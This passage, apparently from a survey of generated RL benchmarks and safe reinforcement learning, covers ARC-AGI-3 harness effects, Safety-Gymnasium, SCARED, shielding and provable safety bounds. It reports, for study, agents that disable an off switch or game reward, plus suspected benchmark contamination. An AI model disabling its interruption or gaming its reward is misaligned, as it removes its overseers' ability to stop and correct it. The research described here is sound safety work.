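### Generating the rules as well as the layout

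A new seed moves the platforms in CoinRun, but the agent always has to reach the coin. Other generators also vary the goal and the rules by combining a small number of parts. Suppose a world has ten objects and a goal is one of five relations between two of them, such as "the ball is next to the cube". There are 45 pairs of objects and so 225 goals. Tasks that require two of these goals at once add 25,200 more. Changing the terrain and the rules multiplies the total.

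DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, generates each task by combining a three-dimensional world, one or more players and a goal for each player. The goals consist of relations between players and objects, such as holding an object or being near it, and the agent can see its own goal. DeepMind kept the test games out of training and wrote some of them by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

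DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, presented in 2023, plays in a later version of XLand with an extra layer of rules. One rule might be that when a yellow ball touches a black cube, both vanish and a purple pyramid appears. If the goal is to hold a purple pyramid and the world contains none, the agent has to make one, and it may have to discover the rule by experiment. As in the RL² trials, it gets several attempts at the same task and keeps its memory between them, so any improvement from one attempt to the next shows how much it has learned during the test.

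Three related benchmarks each isolate part of this problem. DeepMind's Alchemy (2021) focuses on hidden causes. The agent uses potions to make stones more valuable, and the potions' effects change between episodes but follow the same general principles. XLand-MiniGrid (2023) moves XLand's goals and rules to a flat grid, so agents don't need three-dimensional vision and experiments take much less compute. Kinetix (2024) focuses on physics. It generates two-dimensional scenes from shapes, joints and motors. The agent's goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one.

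All of these benchmarks treat hazards as part of the task. An XLand goal can include something to avoid, and touching red in Kinetix loses the game, but neither benchmark keeps a separate count of harm with its own limit.

A generator also doesn't guarantee that researchers will test on newly generated tasks. For *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained an in-context agent on stored data from 209 tasks in ten domains, including 42 Kinetix tasks, and held out another 46 tasks. They used Kinetix as a fixed list of tasks because their method learns from recorded examples. They scored every domain by return, with 0% for random play and 100% for the expert that supplied the examples. After seeing expert demonstrations of the held-out tasks, the agent scored 102% in a driving simulator. How often it hit something also matters for safety, but can't be recovered from the total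 return.

### Six thousand buildings

Most generated benchmarks are games or simulated robots. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) generates buildings, and the agent controls their heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It has a thousand buildings of each of six types, from houses to medium-sized offices. For commercial buildings, the generator starts from a reference design for one of 16 places in North America, then varies the size, windows, insulation and air leakage within limits that suit the climate. A separate generator makes houses typical of Quebec. A tenth of the buildings in each location are kept for testing, so the training and test sets have the same mix of climates.

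The benchmark separates four kinds of change: a new objective in the same building, a new building of the same type, a different set of controls, and a different type of building. In one setting, the agent trains on shops, which have nine controls, and then has to run a small office with ten.

In one experiment, the agents had to keep houses at a constant temperature through the winter. Taboga and colleagues trained a specialist controller for each of 100 test houses and compared these with two general controllers that had trained only on other houses. The specialists did best. The general controller that received a short description of each house, such as its floor area and year of construction, did better than the one that didn't. Both general controllers kept most houses near the right temperature but left a few much too cold or too hot, which a median score would not show.

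The reward at each step combines comfort and energy use:

r = −(average squared temperature error) − w × (energy used ÷ typical energy use),

where typical energy use is that of a conventional controller and w is the weight given to saving energy. Discomfort and energy are both costs in the everyday sense, but here the agent can trade one against the other, and there is no budget for either. When Taboga and colleagues raised w to 5, the agent in a small office learned to switch the system off. The same weight had much less effect on temperatures in a medium-sized office, so a trade-off that seems reasonable in one building can be unacceptable in the next. A constraint on temperature would address this directly.

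### Finding out what the task is

In *Building2Building*, the reward shows the agent at every step how well it is doing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games that give test-takers much less information. The games come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on AI reasoning. A small studio made them by hand, so the benchmark isn't generated, but it also aims to give the agent only tasks that are new to it.

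The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. It is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not how, so it has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Most of the agents tested are large language models, which adapt in the same way as in-context reinforcement-learning agents.

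The designers checked that the games differ enough from one another by asking whether a single program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the two games were probably too similar.

Exploration counts toward the score. Meta-World+ gives an agent ten free episodes on a new task, but here every move on first contact counts, whether the agent is experimenting or carrying out a plan. If a person needs h moves to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

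(h/a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The value of h comes from ten members of the public who tried the game for the first time. It is the median number of moves among those who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values when their number is even. Later levels carry more weight. Time spent thinking between moves is free.

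The ARC Prize Foundation counts risk as one of the resources an agent uses, along with time and data, and measures all of them by the number of moves. It reasons that an agent that makes fewer moves is less exposed to hazards. This is true on average, but it fails when the safe route is longer. If the human baseline is 20 moves, an agent that takes 25 because it goes around a hazard scores 64%, while one that walks through the hazard unharmed in 20 scores 100%. Losing a life lowers the score only through the extra moves needed to recover. The benchmark penalizes wasted exploration more than Meta-World does, but like the others it doesn't record harm separately.

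### Keeping the test private

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models. These games pass through the companies' servers, so there is a small risk of a leak. The foundation guards the other 55 more closely and uses them for a competition with cash prizes. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them mostly different mechanics. Practising on the public games should therefore help less with the private ones than practising on CoinRun's training levels helps with its test levels, which come from the same generator.

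The foundation's early trials support this design. Researchers looked at only three of the public games while building a *harness*, the software that passes a game to a model and manages what the model sees. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) later found a similar problem when it asked language models to revise their own harnesses after practice on a set of development games. Scores on those games could improve while scores on held-out games fell. Of 18 final harnesses that had become cheaper to run, only five gained more than five points on the held-out games. ARC Prize (2026), the announcement of the competition's first milestone prizes, reports that one winner also found results on the public games to be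 an unreliable guide to the hidden leaderboard.

But keeping games secret makes independent research harder. *Schema* (2026) tests its method on the 25 public games because the private ones aren't available for general academic use, although the foundation says scores on public games are not a valid measure of progress. Computing conditions also differ. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates competition entries, which play hidden games offline on one graphics processor within nine hours, from commercial models that play the public games without such limits. Score differences between these groups could come from the games, the hardware or the method.

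### Two scores for one model

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the private games. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Later models have almost no room to score higher with the Provider Adapter harness.

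*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) describes two harnesses that differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness keeps a text record of what the model saw and what it replied, but not the reasoning behind its replies. When the record gets too long, the harness deletes the oldest turns. The instructions invite the model to keep information by repeating it in its replies. The Provider Adapter uses the model provider's own system, which preserves the reasoning between moves and summarises old turns instead of deleting them.

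Suppose that, in a game with unstated rules, the model works out on move 30 that blue cells open doors. If it doesn't write this down and the harness later deletes the turn, it has to discover the rule again. Lencevicius tested the effect of forgetting in a simpler setting, where a small OpenAI model had to use a fact it had seen earlier in an episode. The model always succeeded with its full history, and also with a shortened history if it could look the fact up again. When it couldn't, its success rate fell to 7.5%, close to chance.

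Lencevicius then tested what caused the difference between the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games where the gap was 63 points. Summarizing old turns instead of deleting them closed 86% of the gap if the model was still invited to take notes, and 43% if it wasn't. Adding the model's earlier reasoning to the version without that invitation closed the remaining 57%. These percentages are rough because each configuration had only one run per game, but they suggest that a good memory of old turns can close most of the gap even without the stored reasoning.

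The 62.7% Standard score therefore measures the model with a simple memory that is the same for every provider, while the 99.9% Adapter score measures it with a memory system its own provider built. The Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the Adapter score is closer to what a customer using that provider's system would get. Both results came out on the same day, so the difference between them doesn't show progress over time.

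Greater effort or spending doesn't explain Astra's higher score in the Adapter harness either. The Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also criticises a widely repeated comparison, which it had published itself, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%.

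OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued for keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old turns. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% with these settings. That is almost five times 7.8%, so OpenAI probably used a different baseline when it said its scores had tripled. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that he accepts general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He agreed that different settings make it harder to compare providers fairly, but thought this tolerable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

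### What a generator leaves out

The main objection to generated benchmarks is that the generator's rules limit how new a task can be. Every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, so millions of levels can't show whether an agent would look for a coin elsewhere. Later researchers found agents that had learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues themselves cite an earlier experiment by Justesen and colleagues, in which agents' success on human-made levels depended strongly on which generator had produced their training levels.

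The ARC Prize Foundation adds that mass-generating tasks can ruin a test. A company can ask a model to invent tasks that resemble the benchmark, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts. After millions of these, a new task from the same range will be close to something the model has practised, so the model will hardly need to adapt. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence it cites Google's Gemini 3, which correctly used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning without being given it. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show that it had trained on generated tasks.

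A similar suspicion applies to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

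Defenders of generated tasks can reply that hand-made suites have limits too, since Meta-World's test tasks resemble its training tasks by design. A generator's code at least specifies its limits, so researchers can widen them or keep whole parts of the task space out of training. For example, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers made four new Procgen games for the evaluation instead of relying only on new levels of the 16 public ones.

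Taboga and colleagues offer a more practical defence. They want to train a controller on a range of buildings that includes the one it will run, so that nobody has to build a detailed simulation of each building first. A test inside the generator's range is the right one for this purpose, provided that the range covers the buildings the controller will run.

That condition is hardest to meet for rare hazards, because a generator produces only the hazards its designers thought to include. If none of the generated buildings has a broken temperature sensor, testing a controller on thousands more won't show how it handles that fault.

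## The case for scoring safety separately from success

None of the benchmarks described so far counts harm separately, with its own limit. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning want separate signals for performance and harm, because a single score can be high even when the agent does damage.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point for each box it delivers and loses 0.1 for each collision. If it delivers 20 boxes and has 50 collisions, it scores 15. A robot that delivers 15 boxes and hits nothing also scores 15. A heavier penalty would separate these two robots, but then other pairs would tie. A separate cost signal would record 50 collisions for the first robot and 0 for the second, and a limit of 5 collisions would rule out the first however many boxes it delivers.

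### A score the agent can't see

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave every environment two functions. The agent learns from the first, an ordinary reward. The second, which the agent never sees, measures what the designers actually want, including safety. DeepMind (2017) announced nine of these environments, each a small grid like a chessboard.

In one of them, a box stands between the agent and its goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step subtracts 1. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a longer route and push it sideways, which leaves it movable. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the short route earns a reward of 45 and the long one 43, so an agent that learns only from reward will push the box into the corner because that route is two steps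 shorter. The hidden function subtracts 10 for a box in a corner, so the short route scores 35 and the long one 43.

Another grid has an off switch. The route to the goal passes through a cell that has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. Pressing a button disables this cell but lengthens the route from 8 steps to 12. An agent that ignores the button scores 42 if it isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, an average of −29. An agent that presses the button always scores 38, so the reward strongly favours disabling the off switch. The hidden function counts only episodes without an interruption, so it favours leaving the button alone, which scores 42 rather than 38 in those episodes.

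Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the grids. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden function wherever it differed from the reward. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm has a way to find out about the hidden function. The result shows that a high return can be weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that these two algorithms are unusually dangerous.

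The hidden function still mixes safety with success. An agent that stands still for 100 steps doesn't harm the box but scores −100, while an agent that ruins the box scores 35. Leike and colleagues chose this because they wanted the function to represent everything the designer cares about. A reader has to compare the two functions to assess harm alone.

The grids mainly test what an agent learns from an incomplete reward, and they test transfer only slightly. In the box and off-switch grids, the hidden score measures the agent's behavior in the same environment where it trained. Of the eight safety problems that Leike and colleagues list, only distributional shift is defined by a difference between the training and test environments. Another, safe exploration, concerns whether an agent can respect its constraints while it is still learning, which becomes central when agents must adapt to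 new tasks.

### Costs with their own limits

OpenAI's Safety Gym, from 2019, records harm as a cost, separate from the reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its simulated robots, which steer toward a goal on a flat surface while avoiding unsafe areas, and its many kinds of cost. The agent receives both the cost and the reward, so it can learn from both.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt and extended this suite, partly because the software that connected it to its physics simulator was no longer maintained. Their environments can have several costs, each with its own threshold:

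expected total of cost i ≤ bᵢ, for every cost i.

A designer can set separate limits for entering hazardous areas and knocking over vases, so a robot can't make up for knocking over vases by avoiding hazardous areas. Tasks can also limit how often a robot hits pillars, touches moving objects, crosses a boundary or goes too fast. In many tasks, the constraint directly conflicts with the reward. In the velocity tasks, for example, robots earn more reward by running faster but must stay within a speed limit.

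In the navigation task, a new goal appears at a random position each time the robot reaches the last one, and the pushing task works the same way. The agent must handle new positions, but its body, its task and the kinds of hazard stay the same. This is parametric variation, much like Meta-World's ML1. Moeini and colleagues later had to modify the velocity tasks to test agents on unseen speed limits. They varied the target speed and held some values out of training.

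### Learning from other robots' accidents

An agent usually learns what is dangerous by experiencing it, so it has to behave unsafely many times before it becomes safe. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) pointed out this problem in *MESA*. They proposed using records from robots that had already had accidents in other conditions, which brought constraints into meta-reinforcement learning.

MESA assumes that the unsafe states stay the same from task to task while the dynamics change. For example, a robot should never hit its head on the floor, but different movements lead to this when one of its joints has lost power.

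In the first, MESA learns a *safety critic*, a network that predicts the risk of each action. Let C be 1 in a state that violates the constraint and 0 in any other. The critic estimates

Q(s, a) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …],

where s is the present state, a is the action and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later violations count for less. Because a violation ends the episode, at most one of these terms can be 1, so Q is a discounted probability of a future violation. MESA trains the critic with MAML on stored data from several training environments, looking for starting weights that adapt quickly to new dynamics.

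In the second phase, the critic takes some gradient steps on a small dataset from the test environment. MESA also trains a *recovery policy*, which serves only to reduce risk. In the third phase, the agent starts learning its actual task. It follows its task policy while Q is below a chosen threshold and switches to the recovery policy when Q is higher. The stored data contain many violations, so the critic is pessimistic at first and becomes less so as the agent gains experience.

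Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulated settings. In one, the agent had to balance a pole of length 1 after training on data from poles of length 0.4 to 0.8. In two others, a running robot had a disabled joint. MESA reduced constraint violations by up to half compared with earlier methods, while performing about as well at the task. Its advantage was clearest on the running robots. In the two navigation settings, a simpler critic trained on all the data together did almost as well, probably because changing the dynamics there hardly changed which behaviour was safe.

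One competing method, CARL, generally kept the running robots within their constraints but made little progress at running. Counting violations alone would have favoured CARL, so a safety score is informative only alongside a measure of success.

The training data for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, covered only joints that had failed completely. MESA still had fewer violations than the simpler critic when the test joints kept between 50% and 95% of their power. Its performance also held up with a quarter of the usual test data, but worsened with an eighth.

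The published violation counts begin in the third phase. For HalfCheetah, a random policy had already committed 2,400 violations in the 40,000 steps that make up the small dataset from the test environment. Both MESA and the simpler critic used these data, so the comparison between them is fair. But the new robot, or one just like it, has to crash before the method can start, and the published counts don't include those crashes.

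### Hazards the agent can't see coming

Moeini and colleagues' benchmarks test in-context agents, which must maximise their total return while keeping the expected cost of every test episode, including the first, within the budget.

In SafeDarkRoom, the 9 by 9 grid with 25 hidden hazards, an episode lasts at most 30 steps and ends early if the agent reaches the goal. The agent can remember where it met a hazard and avoid that cell in later episodes. SafeDarkMujoco is a continuous version that uses two of Safety Gym's robots, Point and Car. They sense their own position, rotation and speed, but Moeini and colleagues removed the range sensors that would detect obstacles and the goal. In both benchmarks, goals and hazards cluster near the centre during training and near the edges during testing.

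SafeVelocity uses HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant. Its tasks differ only in their target speed, and the test speeds come from the same range as the training speeds. Moeini and colleagues consider this an easier kind of generalisation.

### Imitating an algorithm as it learns

For comparison, Moeini and colleagues adapted *algorithm distillation*, the method for which *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* is named. Ordinary imitation learning copies an expert who already knows the task. Algorithm distillation copies the process of learning. Researchers first run a standard algorithm on many tasks and save everything it does, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. They then train a network to predict each action from the state and the history before it, by minimising

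−log π(action | state, history).

To predict well, the network has to learn how the algorithm's behaviour improves with experience. On a new task, it can then improve in the same way by continuing its own history, without any change to its weights.

In the safe version, the saved histories include costs. They come from PPO-Lagrangian, a form of PPO that penalizes cost and increases the penalty while the agent is over its limit. The network also receives two targets, the reward it should still collect in the episode and the cost it may still incur. During training these are the true values from the saved episode, and at test time the user sets them. A user can easily set a combination that no policy can achieve, such as a high return at zero cost in an unknown room.

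A variant that needs less compute adds random noise to a good policy's actions instead of recording a real learning process. It failed to generalise in SafeDarkRoom. Moeini and colleagues explain that the noise makes an agent move at random, so the network learns little about how to search for a goal while avoiding obstacles.

### How SCARED works

Moeini and colleagues propose SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual). The method learns by acting in the training tasks and doesn't need saved histories from another algorithm.

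In each round of training, SCARED draws a task and a budget at random, and the agent plays a series of episodes on that task, 50 in SafeDarkRoom and 20 in the other environments. At every step, the network receives the history, including all rewards and costs, and the budget that remains in the current episode. If the budget is 5 and the agent has stepped on two hazards, 3 remain, and the next episode starts again at 5. Because training covers many budgets, the network can learn to explore more boldly when more of the budget remains.

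Two critics then estimate the consequences of each action, one for future reward and one for future cost. The policy changes so as to reduce

−Q_reward + λ × v × Q_cost,

where v is 1 if the episode went over its budget and 0 if it didn't. In an episode that stayed within budget, the second term vanishes and the policy learns only to collect more reward. In an episode that went over, it also learns to avoid cost, and λ, the *multiplier*, determines how strongly.

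The multiplier depends on the worst episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (worst episode's cost − budget)),

where η is a small step size. As long as even one episode tends to exceed the budget, λ keeps rising. It falls only when every episode is below it.

An example shows the reason for both rules. Suppose the budget is 5 and three episodes have costs of 9, 4 and 2, which are +4, −1 and −3 relative to the budget. A standard penalty with one multiplier would add these differences and get 0, so the two episodes under budget would cancel out the one over it. SCARED penalises only the +4, and raises λ because of it. Another solution would be a separate multiplier for each episode, but the number of episodes would then have to stay fixed, and the multipliers for later episodes would get fewer updates if some training runs were shorter. In SafeDarkRoom, Moeini and colleagues found SCARED easier to tune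 and more stable than separate multipliers.

They also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, if the updates converge, the resulting policy satisfies every constraint and has the highest return of any policy that does. They don't prove that the updates will converge. The theory uses the expected cost of an episode, while the training code checks the actual cost of each recorded episode. Since SCARED can train only on the training tasks, the theorem doesn't guarantee safety on a new task from a different distribution.

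### Rising returns and falling costs

Moeini and colleagues tested SCARED with 100 budgets in each environment, drawn from 1 to 10 in SafeDarkRoom, 10 to 50 in SafeDarkMujoco and 0 to 5 in SafeVelocity. In all five environments (counting each robot separately), SCARED's average return rose and its average cost fell as it played more episodes on a new task.

The distilled agent learned in a similar way in SafeDarkRoom, but more slowly and less well. In SafeDarkMujoco, its return improved but its cost did not fall. A benchmark that recorded only the return would have made the agent appear to adapt successfully. With Ant, its cost rose and its return declined.

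Two other methods updated their weights during the test. MAML with a cost penalty did not become both safe and successful in any environment. SafeMeta, which is designed to stay safe while it adapts, earned higher returns in SafeVelocity without reducing its violations. Moeini and colleagues conclude that updating the weights isn't enough and that an agent needs to remember earlier episodes.

SCARED also earned a higher return when the user allowed more cost, and the cost of its worst episode stayed close to the limit. The other methods showed no consistent response to the budget. In SafeDarkRoom and SafeDarkMujoco, however, the tests used unfamiliar layouts but kept the budgets within the range SCARED had trained on.

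SCARED outperformed the distilled agent in SafeDarkRoom with less training and a smaller network. It used about 1 million steps and 6 million parameters, compared with about 4 million steps and 25 million parameters for the distilled agent. But it had a much longer memory. SCARED could take in 1,500 past steps, or 50 full-length episodes in SafeDarkRoom, while the distilled agent could take in 100, or about three. In SafeDarkMujoco the distilled agent's 200 steps also covered fewer than three full-length episodes, so the obstacles' locations may have dropped out of its memory. However, when Moeini and colleagues gave the distilled agent a longer memory in SafeDarkRoom, it did worse. They suggest that long histories are harder to learn from when the data are fixed in advance.

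### Checking each action against the budget

SCARED's network receives the remaining budget as an input, but nothing stops it from choosing an action that will probably exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a check at the moment of choice, which they call a shield. Four critics predict the cost of the rest of the episode for each possible action, and the shield uses the highest of the four predictions, Q, to be cautious. If B is the remaining budget, it multiplies the probability of the action by

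exp(−max(0, Q − B))

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent has 2 remaining in its budget and is equally likely to go left or right. The critics predict a cost of 1 for going left and 5 for going right. Going left is within budget, so its weight stays the same. Going right is 3 over budget, so the shield multiplies its weight by e⁻³, or about 0.05, and the agent now goes left about 95% of the time. For robots with continuous movements, the shield samples eight candidate actions and chooses among them. Kwon and colleagues also tried removing every action over the budget, which gave similar results in most environments. They preferred reweighting because the predictions can be wrong.

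They compared SCARED with and without the shield over a range of budgets. The shield changed the results as follows:

| Environment | Total return | Average episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| SafeDarkMujoco, Point | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| SafeDarkMujoco, Car | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| SafeVelocity, Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| SafeVelocity, HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

In SafeDarkRoom and with Ant, the shield made the agent both safer and more successful. At a budget near 1 in SafeDarkRoom, the total return was above 40 with the shield and below 10 without it, so SCARED alone was far more cautious than its budget required. With HalfCheetah, the shield was too cautious, and the agent lost a large part of its return. The shield's model predicted HalfCheetah's movements less accurately than any other robot's, which may explain the loss.

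For Point and Car, the shield mainly improved the return. Kwon and colleagues report cost reductions of 25.3% and 19.7% for these robots, but those figures leave out the opening episodes, when the shielded agent incurred more cost than SCARED alone. With those episodes included, the reductions are 2.1% and 1.0%, which are a better guide to safe transfer. Kwon and colleagues also loosened SCARED's constraint by limiting the average cost over all episodes instead of the cost of each episode.

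The shield mostly kept the average cost within the budget, except when the budget was so close to zero that a small error was enough to exceed it. Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on how much the predicted safety margin can shrink in one step, but the limit depends on the errors of the learned models. They say this limit doesn't certify the shielded agent as safe.

The two papers aren't independent evidence. Kwon and Moeini are joint first authors of both, and Lu Feng and Shangtong Zhang also worked on both. The second paper tests its shield on the benchmarks from the first, with SCARED as the underlying agent. MESA came from a different group, but it addresses changes in dynamics and doesn't test hidden hazards. A test of SCARED by other researchers, on hazards they designed themselves, would be more convincing than another result from the same team.

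### Hazards without a cost

A cost signal covers only the hazards its designers specified. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a box without breaking a vase, scratching the furniture or bumping into people, and they call listing all such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle". Safety-Gymnasium has a cost for vases, but if its designers had forgotten the furniture, a robot could scratch the tables and still have a perfect safety record. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language models on text versions of DeepMind's grids, similarly argues that there are too many possible safe actions to list without reducing the system to a set of handwritten rules.

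Moeini and colleagues accept part of this. They write that their method needs a cost signal and a suitable budget, which may take expert knowledge to choose, and that it doesn't eliminate risk from hazards nobody has modelled. They recommend using it alongside human oversight and other safety measures.

The objection applies equally to a single reward, since a designer who forgets the furniture will also leave it out of the reward. Separating the signals prevents a high return from offsetting the hazards the designer has listed, though the designer must still list the same hazards. Accident records like those in MESA also reduce the need for foresight, because people can label a harmful event afterward, but the first accident may still be serious.

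Leike and colleagues hoped for agents with a general tendency to avoid side effects, especially irreversible ones. One proposal is to penalise an agent for any difference between the actual world and how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. This would protect vases and furniture without anyone having to list them. But doing nothing is sometimes the worst option. A robot that puts out a fire changes the world a great deal, so the penalty would discourage it from doing its job. Penalising only irreversible changes avoids some of this problem, though Leike and colleagues say that such measures need more research.

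"AI Safety Gridworlds" scores agents with a hidden function written for each environment, and it notes that the function won't necessarily carry over to another example of the same problem. The person scoring the agent therefore has to know the hazards in advance, even though the agent doesn't need to.

SCARED and the shield also need a working cost signal after training. In SafeDarkRoom, the agent learns of a hazard as soon as it steps on one. If a robot in a real home cracks a vase and no sensor registers it, the recorded cost stays at zero, and the robot has no reason to take a different route in the next episode.

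## The case for proving safety on new tasks

A robot that has stayed within its safety limit in a thousand test kitchens can still exceed it in the next one. If all the kitchens come from one distribution, statistics can give an upper bound on how often this happens, but no finite set of tests can guarantee safety in a particular new kitchen. Some researchers therefore want a proof that the agent will stay within a given safety limit on any new task that meets stated assumptions.

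The value of a safety proof depends on what it assumes about the new task, which quantity it bounds, and when the bound applies. A bound on the average cost over many tasks, after the agent has finished learning, is much weaker than one that holds on every task from the first episode.

### A limit on the average over tasks

In *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024, first presented in 2023), Khattar, Ding and colleagues claim the first provable guarantees for safe meta-reinforcement learning. Their agent meets tasks one after another. On each task, it starts from an initial policy and runs an existing algorithm, CRPO, for M steps. CRPO raises the reward while the constraints hold and lowers the cost when one is violated. After each task, the method adjusts the initial policy and the learning rate to make later tasks easier to learn.

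The proof limits the *task-averaged constraint violation*. Write Jₜ for the expected cost of the policy that the agent ends up with on task t, and dₜ for the limit on that task. Over T tasks, the violation is

(1/T) × [(J₁ − d₁) + (J₂ − d₂) + … + (J_T − d_T)].

In the simplest version of the result, the agent finds out the best policy for each task after finishing it. The average violation is then at most a constant times

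√((log T)/T + D²) / √M,

where D measures how far the best policies for the different tasks are from the best single starting policy. The bound shrinks with more steps per task, more tasks and more similar tasks. Khattar and colleagues also prove a version for agents that can only estimate the best policies, with an extra term for the estimation errors. The tasks must share the same states and actions, but this version of the result doesn't require them to come from a fixed distribution. If they have little in common, D is large and the bound is loose.

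An average can hide a large violation on a single task. If 99 tasks have no excess cost and one has an excess of 100, the average excess is 1. The terms in the formula can also be negative, so costs below the limit on some tasks offset violations on others. If 99 tasks end up 1 below their limits and one ends up 99 above, the average violation is 0.

CRPO has a bound for each individual task, but the bound grows with the distance between that task's best policy and the starting policy. A task unlike all the earlier ones therefore gets the weakest bound, even though a user would worry about that task most.

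The limit also applies only to the agent's policy after M steps, so it doesn't cover what the agent does while learning. The starting policy must also give every action at least a small probability in every state, because otherwise CRPO's bound can become infinite. If driving off a cliff is one of the actions, the agent has to start each new task with some chance of doing it.

### A limit at every adaptation step

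SafeMeta, the method that Moeini and colleagues compared with SCARED, comes from Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Its training looks for a starting policy that satisfies the constraints on every task in the distribution and earns a high reward after adaptation. On a new task, SafeMeta then changes this policy step by step. With a single constraint, each step multiplies the probability of an action by

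exp((A_reward − u × A_cost)/η)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A_reward is the extra reward the action brings compared with the policy's average, and A_cost is the extra cost. The multiplier u sets the weight on cost, and a larger η makes the step smaller.

Xu and Zhu prove that if the policy is within every limit before a step, and a parameter that controls the step size has a suitable value, the policy is still within every limit afterwards and earns at least as much reward. The next step can then start from the new policy, so every policy in the sequence is safe. Xu and Zhu call this *anytime safety*. The limits are still on expected cost, but they apply to each task separately and hold throughout adaptation.

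Strict safety comes with a weaker guarantee on reward. The training problem includes an allowance for how far the starting policy may exceed a limit. With an allowance of zero, the adapted policies stay strictly within the limits, but the proof compares their reward only with that of a deliberately cautious policy. With a larger allowance, the proof compares their reward with that of the best policy that stays within the limits, but the adapted policies may exceed the limits by an amount that depends on the task distribution. A user who relies on anytime safety therefore has to check that the allowance is zero.

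Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, point out another assumption, that the agent knows how the new task works. It needs this knowledge to calculate A_reward and A_cost exactly. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it would have to estimate them from experience, and the estimates could be wrong.

Xu and Zhu report "strict safety compliance" in their experiments with simulated robots. Their charts for two of the environments plot the highest cost across all test tasks instead of the average, so a single task that went far over the limit would be easy to see.

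### A cautious policy and a list of candidates

Ni and Kamgarpour's own method doesn't assume that the agent knows the new task. It trains in a simulator, where violations do no harm, to produce one cautious policy and a list of more ambitious candidates.

The algorithm starts training by drawing many tasks from the distribution and reducing them to a smaller set of representatives. One task can represent another if their rewards, costs, starting states and transition probabilities all differ by at most a small number, ε. If the representatives might still miss too much of the distribution, the algorithm doubles the number of tasks and tries again. For each representative, it finds a near-optimal policy and records its expected reward and cost. It also finds a single cautious policy that stays within the limit on all the representatives by a safety margin.

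On the real task, the agent picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward but starts by running only the cautious policy. It then chooses between the two at random before each episode, taking the candidate with a small probability α, and follows its choice until the episode ends.

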